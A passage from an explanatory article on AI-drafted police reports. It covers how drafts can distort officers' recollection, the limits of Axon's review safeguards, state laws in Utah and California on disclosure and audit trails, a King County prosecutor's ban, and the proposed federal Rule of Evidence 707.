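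An officer's signature is a weaker check on the report if the draft has influenced the officer's memory. Axon's standard wording has officers confirm that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection". An officer who has come to remember a false detail from the draft can therefore sign honestly and still be wrong. By contrast, the Oklahoma City sergeant did not remember hearing the colour of the car, though the microphone had picked it up. Strictly speaking, he could confirm that detail from the recording but not from his recollection.

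An officer could avoid both problems by writing a short account from memory before opening the draft. One of the US Department of Justice's options similarly has officers write before they watch the recording. A reader could then see what the officer remembered unaided and what came from the recording. However, writing the account would take some of the time the program is supposed to save.

Departments can turn on two features meant to make officers read drafts carefully. One inserts absurd sentences that the officer has to delete before submitting the report, such as Axon's example about an international spy network of "highly trained squirrels". The other requires the officer to change a minimum amount of text. An officer can catch the absurd sentences by skimming, because they stand out as much as the frog did in Utah, and can meet the editing minimum by rewording sentences that were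 already correct. Neither feature requires the officer to notice when the draft contains a plausible answer that isn't in the recording.

Replaying the recording is a better check, and Axon displays the video and transcript beside the draft. Mustafa and Husain propose that a person use the footage to verify every AI output that goes into a police record. They say this may shift the work of reviewing footage rather than reduce it. They did not test how well reviewers catch errors.

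### Rules on disclosure and keeping drafts

Two American states passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025. According to EFF's summary, Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on any report that contains text from generative AI, and the officer must certify that they checked the report for accuracy. The disclaimer gives defence lawyers a reason to look more closely at reports that experienced supervisors could not recognize as AI-written, but it doesn't identify which sentences the program wrote.

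California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, goes further. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill lists three requirements that bear on evidence:

- The department has to keep the first draft that the AI produced.
- It has to keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which audio or video the report came from.
- Only the final version, after the officer's review, counts as the officer's official statement.

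The committee also added limits on what the companies may do with the data. The state's police chiefs' association and a large organization representing officers opposed the bill, while the privacy group Oakland Privacy and the Los Angeles County Board of Supervisors supported it.

The audit trail is the most valuable part for anyone checking a report, because it identifies the recording used. It doesn't identify the moment in the recording that supports a given sentence. According to the analysis, the trail also leaves out details that an officer typed in, which Draft One doesn't store.

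Checking also requires that the recording still exist. According to Princeton Engineering, most American departments discard footage after 90 days unless it is part of an investigation. If a complaint about a routine stop comes after that, the first draft may still exist when the recording does not. Reviewers could then see what the officer changed, but not whether either version was true. EFF calls the California law a good first step, but says it is unclear whether products like Draft One comply with existing laws on keeping public records.

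Prosecutors can also set limits, since they decide which reports to use. In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept narratives written with AI help. It worried that officers might certify a report as true without noticing the program's errors, though it left open the possibility of accepting such reports once the technology improved. The ban depends on officers complying, because prosecutors would probably be no better than supervisors at telling AI text from an officer's own.

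The federal judiciary's rule-makers published a proposed Rule of Evidence 707 in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It would apply to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a person would count as expert testimony. A court could admit such evidence only if it met the reliability standards for experts, such as sufficient data and sound methods. If the proposal passes every remaining stage, it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

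Rule 707 might not apply to most AI-drafted police reports. An officer who signs the text adopts it as their own statement, and an officer's account of what they saw is not usually expert testimony. Federal rules already keep most such written observations out of evidence against a defendant at a criminal trial, where the officer has to testify in person. The federal rules of evidence also mostly don't apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant or decides on bail, or when lawyers negotiate a plea. Ferguson notes that police reports shape these decisions, among others.
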